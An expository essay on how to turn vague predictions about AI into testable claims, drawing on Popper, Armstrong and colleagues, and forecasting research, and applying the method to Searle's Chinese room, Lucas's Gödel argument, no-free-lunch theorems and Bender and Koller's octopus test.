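# Turning vague AI predictions into testable claims: the method and its pitfalls

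## What makes a prediction testable, and how a vague one is converted

A prediction is testable when people who disagree about it could agree, before the event, on what would count against it. People have been making predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the first computers. Some expected machines to match human thought within a generation, some thought no machine ever could, and others named the year when particular jobs would disappear. Many of these predictions have passed their dates, and it is still unclear whether they came true, because their wording was loose or they rested on philosophical claims that no observation could test. Philosophers of science have worked on what makes a prediction testable, and so have the people who run forecasting platforms, which are websites where participants put probabilities on future events and are scored once the outcomes are known.

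*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives this 2011 claim as an example of a dated forecast: "Within a decade, AIs will be replacing scientists and other thinking professions". By 2021, DeepMind's program AlphaFold could work out the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences, a job that used to take a laboratory months or years. One reader might conclude that AI had begun replacing scientists on schedule. Another might point out that American employers had more people in scientific jobs in 2021 than in 2011, and that AlphaFold mostly gave biologists more to do. These readers agree on the facts about 2021 but disagree about what "replacing" means, so more research results would not settle their dispute.

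### Predictions as statements that rule out futures

Armstrong and colleagues count as a prediction any statement that rules out some possible futures. It does not need a date. It can be conditional, such as the claim that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. It can also be a claim of impossibility, as when the law of conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work.

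This standard is rooted in Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935 in German, 1959 in English), he proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this test, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. Popper added that the more a statement rules out, the more information it gives about the world. By that measure, the forecast about scientists gives very little, because its wording rules out hardly any possible outcome for 2021.

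He also pointed to an asymmetry that matters for AI. One counterexample refutes a universal statement, but no number of favourable cases proves it. "No computer will ever write a good novel" can therefore be proved wrong but never finally proved right. "Some day a computer will write a good novel" has the opposite problem. It can never be proved wrong, because the novel may still come however long we wait. Replacing "some day" with a deadline such as "by 2030" makes it possible for the prediction to fail.

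Untestable statements can still be meaningful. Popper proposed falsifiability as a convention for separating two kinds of meaningful statement, and he called it a myth that he had offered it as a test of meaning. He rejected the doctrine of the logical positivists, a school of philosophers active when he wrote, that a sentence nobody could verify had no meaning. He also granted that speculative ideas, such as ancient atomism, had helped science. Armstrong and colleagues likewise describe their interest in testable claims as a choice of focus. If a thesis about machine consciousness excludes no observable future, observation cannot settle it, but the thesis may still be true and matter a great deal.

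Popper conceded that a determined person can always rescue a claim by changing a definition after the fact or adding a convenient assumption. His answer was to make a ban on such rescues part of the scientific method. For predictions about AI, this means writing down what the words mean before the outcome is known.

### The steps of the method

Armstrong and colleagues offer more a set of tools than a fixed procedure, and they remark that scholars have published surprisingly little on how to clarify an argument's assumptions. Ordering their tools and combining them with the practices of forecasting platforms gives six steps.

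1. Find what the author wrote at the time. People unconsciously edit their memories and recall having been right, so later clarifications do not count. The reader should also set aside everything that has happened since.
2. List the ambiguous terms, and replace each with something that people can observe or measure. This replacement is called operationalization. In the forecast about scientists, "AIs" could mean tools in a scientist's hands or systems that work unsupervised, "replacing" could refer to tasks or to posts, and "thinking professions" has no clear edge at all.
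3. Expose the hidden assumptions, the premises that the argument needs but does not state. Here one of them is that employers who can get research done more cheaply will employ fewer researchers. They might as easily commission more research.
4. State the most reasonable testable version. "Will be replacing" describes a process under way, so a fair version cannot demand empty laboratories. A candidate: at the end of 2021 fewer people in the United States work as scientists than in 2011, or fewer work in some other profession that requires a degree, and employers give software as the main reason.
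5. Fix a date, a source and a judge. Together with the definitions these form the resolution criteria, the written rules for which events make the prediction count as true or false. Government statistics can supply the head counts. The reason behind a fall needs a survey of employers, which somebody has to run. The judge is a named person or panel who applies the rules when events fit them badly.
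6. Only then ask whether the claim is true. For scientists it fails on the head count alone. For the other professions it hangs on that survey, and if nobody ran one in 2021, nobody can go back and do it.

The third step, stating the assumptions behind a prediction, is the easiest to skip and often the most useful. In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. They hoped to make progress on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a leading computer of the day, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory and was far simpler than a brain. Anybody who expected to build AI on such a machine was therefore assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted. In 1955 it was not obvious whether that was true. Stating the assumption gives optimists and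 pessimists a narrower question to debate and makes it clearer whose expertise is relevant.

For predictions that extend a trend, where the assumptions are harder to see, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, holds up well because few plausible accidents would have ended it, provided a technological civilisation survived. Someone who thinks it would have failed without free markets has found one of its assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson's model holds up less well. It projects a coming AI revolution from the spacing of earlier upheavals such as farming and industry, and either could plausibly have happened at a very different time.

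### Widening and narrowing a claim

People can cheat at the fourth step, often without meaning to. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the purpose is to obtain a useful testable claim, not for people to weaken an argument they dislike or strengthen one they favour. They refer to the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, whose satirical manual on winning arguments opens with the advice to interpret an opponent's proposition as broadly as possible and one's own as narrowly as possible, because a broader statement is open to more objections. In his example, he had claimed that the English were supreme in drama, and his opponent replied that they could do nothing in music, and hence nothing in opera. Schopenhauer's claim covered tragedy and comedy, but his opponent had widened it to everything performed on a stage. Schopenhauer's remedy was to state the point at issue accurately.

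The forecast about scientists can be read as a stronger or weaker claim, where a stronger claim rules out more possible futures. A critic might choose a strong reading, that no human scientists would be left in 2021. This is a straw man, a version easier to refute than what the author said. An admirer might choose a weak reading, that software would do some tasks that scientists used to do by hand. This is a steelman, a version harder to refute than the original. It rules out almost no futures, and it is no better as a test than the straw man because it was already true in 2011 and so could not fail.

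Schopenhauer also noticed that contradiction irritates people into overstating their case. They did make the exaggerated claim, so a reader who attributes it to them has not distorted anything, but it may be a poor guide to their original argument.

Even careful analysts can judge a prediction by something other than its wording. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth predictions turned out to be very wrong, since every task on the list proved much harder than the organisers thought. But the forecast in the proposal was only that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over a summer, and a single good result on one problem would satisfy that. The verdict fits the confidence of the whole document better than it fits the forecast's wording, so anyone grading the proposal would have to decide which to grade and state that choice.

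One safeguard is to judge the claim without knowing who made it. When that is impossible, Armstrong and colleagues advise imagining a different author, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the reader then interprets the claim differently, they were judging the person who made it rather than the claim itself.

### Why the converted claim rules out less

Even an honest conversion usually leaves a claim that rules out less than the original seemed to. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds, who built on a family of mathematical results known as "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Asking which observations this rules out shows that it excludes almost no futures with powerful AI, though at first it seems to exclude them all. It allows a program to outperform every human in every situation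 that a human will ever meet, because "every circumstance" in the theorem includes endless artificial ones that never arise.

Stating a prediction's hidden assumption also narrows the claim. "Scientists will lose their jobs" becomes "if cheaper research leads employers to hire fewer researchers, scientists will lose their jobs", which doesn't cover futures where the condition fails. Because the new claim rules out less, it is more likely to be true. An author who wanted to make a bold claim may still be disappointed, but often the original seemed bold because it was vague, and readers took it to mean something stronger than the argument supported.

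### Faults in the wording

A claim can meet all of these requirements and still fail as a question because its writer did not foresee how the criteria would apply to actual events. Four faults are common.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A key term has several meanings | "Will AGI exist by 2030?", when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds do, has no agreed definition |
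| Underspecification | The rules do not cover an outcome that could easily occur | "Will a study find that AI reads X-rays better than radiologists?", when a study finds it better on fractures and worse on tumours |
| Spurious resolution | An outcome meets the written rules without the event that the writer had in mind | "Will a scientific journal list an AI as an author?", when one journal does so as a publicity stunt |
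| Trivial pathway | The answer turns on something beside the point | "When will a program beat the champion of this obscure board game?", when it depends on whether anyone pays for an attempt |

A badly chosen number causes a similar problem. The year in which AI can do 100 percent of jobs may depend on a few unusual occupations, while AI could be able to do 99 percent much earlier.

Ordinary words can be as ambiguous as grand ones. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, Rethink Priorities, 2021) describes a bet, worded in 2016, on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. That year the bettors needed an arbiter, because it was unclear what "regularly" required, what counted as a restaurant, and whether a test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away was selling it.

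Gil distinguishes ambiguity from misalignment, where a question may be clearly worded but its literal meaning differs from its intent. The exchange Tradesports once offered contracts on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details, which it treated as intelligence matters, so the exchange had to settle the contracts as though there had been no launch. Naming an official source is usually good practice, but the contracts also needed a fallback in case that source would not comment.

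Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. Tight wording prevents the judge from correcting a perverse result. Looser wording lets a trusted judge follow the spirit of the question, but then forecasters must predict the judge's decision as well as the event, and Gil expects this to keep some of them away. A tolerable compromise is to follow the wording when it is clear and the question's intent when it isn't, though people disagree about whether the wording is clear in a given case.

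A forecast with clear criteria may still lack the evidence needed to check it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the public record behind forecasts that extend trends in AI. One popular measure is the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Somebody might forecast that a model trained with ten times the computing power will manage tasks three times as long. Checking this requires both a training compute estimate and a time horizon, but only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample had a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. METR has also changed its test. For seven systems scored under both an old and a new version, Costa found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a roughly 2.3-fold increase on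 the new one. An estimate from seven systems is rough, but it is enough to show that a forecast of "eight-hour tasks by June" should name the version of the test.

### Questions written by AI

Writing good criteria takes hours of skilled work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues tried to automate this work at scale in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (January 2026). Their AI agents read news articles and company analyses, searched the web, proposed rough questions and rewrote them with precise criteria. Other agents then graded each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether another agent could find the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept.

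An expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100 of the remaining questions and found three that had to be annulled because the data they relied on was unavailable. One of these was bad luck, as a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96 percent of the system's questions are unambiguous and can be settled. They estimate an annulment rate of roughly 4 percent for their own questions, compared with a historical rate of about 8 percent at Metaculus, a leading platform where people write the questions.

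The result is impressive, but with only three failures in the sample, the plausible range for the system's annulment rate runs from 1.1 to 8.4 percent, which includes the human figure. When Bosse and colleagues showed 149 questions to outside forecasters, the forecasters rejected 12, again about 8 percent, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 96 percent also covers only the questions that survived heavy filtering. The agents drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, roughly one in nine. They did this work in the autumn of 2025, and newer models may well discard fewer drafts.

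Bosse and colleagues told the agent that rewrote their questions that faithfulness to the original was desirable but quality came first, and that it should freely change numerical thresholds if that made the outcome more uncertain. If war between China and Taiwan was hard to define, the agent could ask instead about a number of missiles fired within a day. This is sensible when the aim is to produce many good questions, because a topic that is hard to make precise can be dropped. Someone converting a particular philosopher's claim cannot drop the topic or change what the claim means. All the questions were also about events in the last months of 2025, and AI was not one of their twelve topics. Bosse and colleagues did not measure how often a machine can turn a given vague claim about AI into a clear one with the same meaning.

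### Rigor against relevance

Making a question more precise tends to move it away from what people cared about, as when missiles stand in for a war. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls this the rigor-relevance trade-off. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve. Questions that resolve within a year or two can have excellent criteria, but their bearing on the larger matter is open to dispute.

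The forecast about scientists drifts in this way. People want to know whether AI is doing the work of scientists. The official count of people in scientific jobs serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that question, and it is precise, free and published on schedule. But a cut in research budgets would lower the count even if AI had no effect, and a boom in research could raise it while AI took over most of the thinking. Adding the employers' reasons to the criteria restores some of the relevance, but requires a survey that may never happen.

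Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of questions rather than one perfect question. Some would be easy to settle but of doubtful relevance, and others plainly relevant but hard to settle. Several modest indicators, each tied differently to the long-run outcome, are together less noisy than any one alone. Karger and colleagues cite a 2015 exercise in which experts picked three early signs of a world where AI upends white-collar work by about 2040. The experts looked for signs that would correlate strongly with the outcome but only weakly with each other, so that each would add information.

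For questions that nobody can check for decades, Karger and colleagues propose having two teams with strong records each predict the other team's median answer, which the organisers can score the next day. This measures agreement among good forecasters, however, and Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. The score is a weak substitute for the actual answer, though it may help keep forecasters careful while they wait.

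### Whether a test bears on the dispute

A question can be clear, faithful to the original prediction and easy to settle, yet still be useless to people who disagree. They need a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one of them. The likelihood ratio measures how much an outcome should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the outcome if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying the odds a person gave the first view before the test by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

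Suppose Ana believes AI will do most scientific work by 2035 and Ben believes it will not. They consider three tests for the coming year and write down how likely a "yes" would be if Ana is right and if Ben is right. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns assume an observer who starts out thinking Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right.

| Test | If Ana is right | If Ben is right | Ratio for "yes" | Belief in Ana's view after "yes" | After "no" |
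|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top score on a science exam for AI rises | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 51% | 29% |
| A large drug company closes a research department and gives its work to AI | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% | 40% |
| A government dismisses all its scientists in favour of AI | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 99% | 50% |

A rising exam score would barely favor Ana's view over Ben's, though it would make headlines and she would be tempted to claim it as a victory. Ben expected it too, and the ratio is only 1.03. A "no" would be stronger evidence, but both think it very unlikely. The mass dismissal has an enormous ratio but will almost certainly not happen, which would leave the neutral observer at 50 percent. The drug company is the best one to bet on. A "yes" there would move the observer's odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Someone who began on Ben's side, giving Ana's view 10 percent, would move from odds of 1:9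 to 4:9, or about 31 percent. That person would still lean towards Ben, but their odds would have grown by the same factor of four as the neutral observer's.

Karger and colleagues state both requirements. A good question has a likelihood ratio well away from 1, and its informative outcome is not extremely rare. They also suggest a way to compare questions before any of them resolve. Forecasters estimate the probability of some later event twice, once supposing that the early question resolves "yes" and once supposing "no". The result is the gap between the two average estimates divided by the typical spread of opinion within each case. In their example, the early question is whether AI will score above 70 percent on a particular set of programming problems by 2030, and the later event is world economic growth above 15 percent a year by 2045. The estimate is 45 percent after a "yes" and 10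 percent after a "no". If opinions within each case spread by about 10 points (a figure added here for the arithmetic), the result is 3.5. For a question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, the estimate is 15 percent either way, so the result is zero. The method compares opinions, so it will miss a link that no forecaster has thought of.

Arguments without such tests can go on for a long time. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters", generalists chosen for their forecasting skill, discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

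### When the author disowns the claim

The steps so far assume that the author meant to predict something. Often a reader has to draw a testable claim from an argument whose author never stated it in that form, and the author may fairly disown that claim. For example, a philosopher may argue that no program really understands language, as John Searle did with his Chinese room, but add that a program could still behave exactly as if it did. If a reader then predicts that programs will fail at translation, and they succeed, the philosopher can reply that he never claimed they would fail.

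Armstrong and colleagues anticipate the complaint and do not consider it fatal. They want to make a large philosophical literature useful for prediction, and sometimes the intuitions behind an argument are testable even though the argument itself is not. The test then applies to the extracted claim and does not require the author's consent.

The objection still has some force, because the failure of an extracted claim may not refute the argument behind it. Popper observed that scientists derive predictions from a theory with the help of other statements they already accept. If the claim follows only from the argument plus an added assumption, its failure shows that at least one of the two is false, but not which. For example, a reader might add the assumption that a system without understanding will translate badly. If the system translates well, the philosopher can reject that assumption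 and keep the argument. An honest extraction therefore includes the added assumption and the name of the person who added it.

It also matters when the author objects to the added assumption. An objection made before the result is known helps the reader see where they disagree. But an author who accepted the assumption in print and drops it after the translations turn out well is making the kind of rescue that Popper wanted the method to forbid. If the author is alive, it is simpler to ask what observation would count against the argument. If the author says none would, the reader can stop looking for a prediction in it.

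## Arguments that machines cannot understand: Searle, Lucas and the octopus test

Some of the best-known arguments about AI come from philosophers and linguists who hold that a machine cannot understand, or cannot equal a mind, however well it performs. Several of these arguments rule out very little about how programs will behave, although people often treat them as forecasts that AI will fail. Deriving a testable prediction from one of them requires an added premise that its author may never have accepted.

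### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never said so, because the programmers had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) tried to refute this claim in *Minds, brains, and programs*.

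Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

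Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that the right program is by itself a mind. He accepted computers as tools for studying the mind, and he thought that machines could think, since he counted brains as machines. But he denied that running a program is ever enough for understanding. He held that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical "causal powers", and that a simulated brain would not understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet.

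Armstrong and colleagues report that Searle is very clear that the Chinese room thought experiment puts no limits on what an AI can do. Searle never says this in quite those words. The closest he comes is writing, near the end of his paper, that a system could match a native speaker's inputs and outputs and "still not understand Chinese, regardless of how it was programmed". The thought experiment also depends on this point, because it starts with a program that already answers as well as a native speaker. So a chatbot's exam results, good or bad, are not evidence for or against his argument.

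The most common objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Many philosophers find this unconvincing, but no experiment will settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same answers to come out of the room, so every possible result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

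### Will philosophy help the engineers?

Armstrong and colleagues therefore drew three predictions from the intuitions and side arguments around the thought experiment. One is that philosophical progress on the gap between syntax (the rules for handling symbols) and semantics (what the symbols mean) may help people design better AI.

Armstrong and colleagues started from Searle's attack on the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. If Searle is right that a thermostat has none, one can ask what a more complicated machine would need in order to have them. Armstrong and colleagues then add a premise of their own, that whatever it needs would also be useful in an AI. Searle, however, writes that a simulation needs only the right input and output and a program that turns one into the other, so real understanding plays no part in it.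 He could accept the prediction if "better AI" meant "AI that truly understands", but the prediction would then be close to a tautology.

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged this prediction correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI as proof. That is weak evidence, because researchers can abandon a method that works badly without relying on a theory of meaning. The verdict looks even weaker now that language models descend from the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history of the field, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick recalls one of the inventors stressing that the design owed nothing to insights from language. Ray Mooney, another veteran, still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he had not realised that such a model could do amazing things when trained on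 enough data.

A defender might reply that linguists and philosophers had long suggested that a word's meaning shows in how people use it, and that learning from text uses this idea. That is fair, but the idea bypasses Searle's gap without closing it. The word "may" is a larger problem, because almost no outcome could prove the prediction wrong. A testable version would be that by 2030 the developers of a leading model will credit a published philosophical account of meaning with a measured improvement. It is hard to name such a case up to 2026.

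### Will symbolic AI fail?

When Searle wrote, most AI researchers built programs out of explicit symbols and logical rules, an approach later called "good old-fashioned AI". A famous example, SHRDLU, could carry out a command to pick up a big red block in a small world of blocks. Armstrong and colleagues read Searle as warning that labels like "red" and "block" gave the program no grasp of those concepts outside that world. From this they extract the prediction that supporters of symbolic AI wrongly credit such programs with understanding, and that the symbolic approach will not succeed.

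Searle wrote that a programmed computer understands what a car or an adding machine understands, "namely, exactly nothing". To predict from this that computers will fail at some task, we must also assume that a program without understanding will sooner or later perform badly. Searle does not assert this, and in his thought experiment a symbolic program succeeds completely.

The forecast has been accurate so far if "succeed" means reaching something like general human ability. As of 2026, nobody had done that by writing out rules, and the systems that came closest learned from data. But symbolic programs did succeed at many narrower jobs, such as checking proofs and planning routes, so a reader with a more modest definition of success could conclude that the forecast was wrong.

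It is less clear that Searle deserves any credit. His objection applies to every program on every computer, including the neural networks that replaced symbolic AI, so it cannot explain why symbolic AI stalled and neural networks worked. Armstrong and colleagues write in their discussion that the decline of symbolic AI does not vindicate Searle and only supports his intuition that the early designers were missing something, but a page later they count the prediction as correct. Their first, more cautious statement is better.

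### Will brain-like machines do better?

The remaining prediction comes from an imagined race between two teams to build a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. One team uses standard programming on a computer, the other uses brain tissue or brain-like components, and the teams are otherwise evenly matched. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine might truly understand. Armstrong and colleagues add what they call a reasonable assumption, that understanding is harder to simulate for a system that lacks it, so the second team is more likely to win. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge the prediction.

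Searle's paper gives some reason to doubt the added assumption, because he thought that the right program would be enough for a perfect simulation. A reader who accepts the assumption anyway can try applying it to language models, which by 2026 have passed some versions of the Turing test. These models are artificial neural networks, large collections of simple units loosely inspired by neurons, which learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. But they run on ordinary digital chips, so it is unclear which of the two teams built them.

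An engineer would probably take "brain-like" to describe how a system is organised. On that reading, neural networks belong to the team with brain-like components, so that team won and the prediction came true. The prediction's wording gives this reading some support, since nobody builds a neural network by "standard programming techniques" alone.

Searle would not have counted neural networks as brain-like. He considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is far closer to a brain than any current language model. He then replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes produce the right answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firings without the causal powers that produce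 understanding. If "brain-like" means having those powers, a neural network on ordinary chips is an ordinary computer program. The prediction then looks false so far, because chips are well ahead and nobody has built a talking machine out of living neurons.

Since the prediction rests on Searle's intuition, what he meant by the term should count for more than what an engineer means by it. Even so, the most anyone can conclude is that the prediction has been false so far. It applies only when everything else is equal, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and very little on machines made of living cells. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a new material has the right causal powers, either. Searle called that an empirical question but offered no test for it. A usable version of the prediction would have to specify the materials, such as "living neurons", and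 compare projects with similar budgets.

Some of Searle's critics suggested that AI need not mean digital computers, and could include any future device with the right causal powers. Searle's only objection was that this replaced the precise claim he was attacking with a vague one, which left no testable hypothesis for him to argue against.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931 to argue that no machine could equal a human mind. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving new statements from them. For any such system that contains ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system could prove G, G would be false. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove G, which makes G true.

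Lucas took a computer to be a formal system of this kind, so it can never prove G. A human who follows the reasoning above can see that G is true, and Lucas concluded that the human mind is not a machine.

Armstrong and colleagues do not see how to test this conclusion, because it sets no limit on what a machine can do. A program might fail to prove one peculiar sentence about itself and still do everything a working mathematician does. They draw a much weaker claim from the intuition behind the argument: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs."

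They also identify a hidden assumption that a real program on a real computer behaves like an ideal reasoner, which instantly knows everything that follows from its axioms, rather than like a person. People often contradict themselves and carry on, and they have blind spots of their own. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence stating that Lucas could not consistently assert it, though everyone else can.

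Language models have turned out to resemble people more than an ideal reasoner. Their text is often right and sometimes inconsistent, and they can go through Gödel's reasoning about a given formal system much as a textbook does. Gödel's theorem still applies to any formal system that a computer runs. But a model's answers are not the theorems of a single consistent system, so we can't use the theorem to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

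Whether the weaker prediction came true depends on what counts as "a problem". Self-reference has troubled theorists. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty, closely related to Gödel's theorem, that arises when an idealised agent tries to trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. But as of 2026 there is little sign that self-reference has held back the systems people actually use. Neither answer tells us much about Lucas's argument that a machine can't equal a mind, because the extracted prediction assumes that advanced AI will exist and have some trouble.

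### Edmonds and the no free lunch theorems

Bruce Edmonds used the no free lunch theorems to argue that no intelligence can win in every circumstance, a claim that Armstrong and colleagues found to rule out almost nothing. To see the idea in a simple case, suppose a program watches two tosses of a coin and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three tosses. Every rule, whether "guess the same as the last toss" or "guess the opposite", is right for exactly four of them, because each pair of opening tosses can be followed by heads or tails and the rule can match only one. The theorems extend this kind of result to learning and search in general, showing that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

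If we replace heads and tails with wet and dry days, and the weather repeats itself 70 percent of the time, "same as yesterday" is right 70 percent of the time and "opposite of yesterday" only 30 percent. The theorem still holds, but it concerns an average over all possible worlds, most of which are pure noise, rather than any particular world.

Edmonds's result counts against AI only if an AI would have to beat all other systems at every task, a standard that humans don't meet either. The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers, so they give no reason to expect machines to fall short of human ability. Hardly anyone expects a single system to beat all others even at guessing random noise, so proof that this is impossible should not change many minds about AI.

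### The octopus test

Searle accepted that a machine might behave perfectly but denied that it would understand. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made a claim that is easier to disprove. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning and that it would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Bender and Koller define "form" as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. They define "meaning" as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. Understanding is getting from *e* to *i*. A language model, in their sense, is a system trained only to predict strings of text, so it is trained on many *e*'s but no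 *i*'s. They do not think more text can help, because it only supplies more *e*'s.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the sort of compliment B used to send, and A may be satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail at this point.

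Bender and Koller also tried a real model, GPT-2, in place of the octopus. OpenAI had released it in 2019. When they entered a plea that began "Help! I'm being chased by a bear!", the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more helpful prompt, in which a man called Robinson makes the same plea and a survivalist begins to answer, and printed the first five completions. In one, Robinson is told to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, he is told that placing the sticks over his head will stop his heart and take away his fear. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other was a passage of fiction with no number in it. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

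OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, a few weeks before the conference where Bender and Koller presented the paper. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their prompts on it. Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Models can now do much harder mathematics. In a March 2025 debate with Bender, summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described models working on mathematical problems that no human could solve alone.

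### Argument or illustration?

Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, thinks that reading these answers as a refutation of the octopus test misses the point. The scenarios, Michael writes, are "illustrative, not diagnostic". Bender gave a similar explanation in the conference's online chat, where she said she wanted to show what was missing from the octopus's input rather than determine when it could fool A. Bender (2025) left out the catapult and the bear when she summarised the thought experiment on a lecture slide as the claim that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. On this view, a model that gives good advice about bears may be repeating what park rangers have published, and nobody should mistake that for understanding.

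Michael also objects that Branwen had to engineer his prompts to get good answers. But Bender and Koller did some prompt engineering too, trying several characters and keeping Robinson and the survivalist because that pair gave the best completions.

Michael has a better reason for discounting the prompts, and it weakens Bender and Koller's argument. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and a web page about a man and a bear may well continue with terrible advice. Michael gives a similar example from BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. Its top suggestion for "A robin is not a ___" was "robin". The model may not have understood negation, or its training may not have favored true sentences over likely ones. A bad answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since the prompt may not have elicited it. Good answers to new questions are stronger evidence that a model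 has an ability, because it must have some way of producing them.

The bear example can fairly be called only an illustration, but the remark about arithmetic was a prediction that no pure language model could do a specific task. GPT-3, which learned from text alone, got the sums right at about the time the paper came out.

This doesn't refute the whole argument, because the prediction also needed the premise that arithmetic requires a connection from words to something outside language. Bender and Koller state this premise themselves, but they can now give it up and hold that a system can add without knowing what numbers are. They had already described a similar response for translation. If programs that learned each language from separate texts came to translate as accurately as programs trained on matched translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it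 might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. They published this before the result was known, so it is not the kind of after-the-fact rescue that Popper wanted to ban. But if every success is taken to show only that the task did not need meaning, no success can count against the theory.

In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. They accept that this is unfair, which they say is the point, because nothing in the code shows what a program does. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get some meaning from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary text also contains a lot of similar material, such as worked sums, recipes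 and reports of what happened when people tried things. Whether a model can learn to use this material without special equipment is much closer to a crux than the bear example is. GPT-3's arithmetic suggests that models can, at least for small sums.

The remaining claim is that some test would expose the octopus in the end. Koller agreed in the chat that unrestricted communication would eventually do so. Michael observes that this is a weak claim, because it requires only that such a test exists. It also has no deadline, so a model could pass a thousand tests without refuting it.

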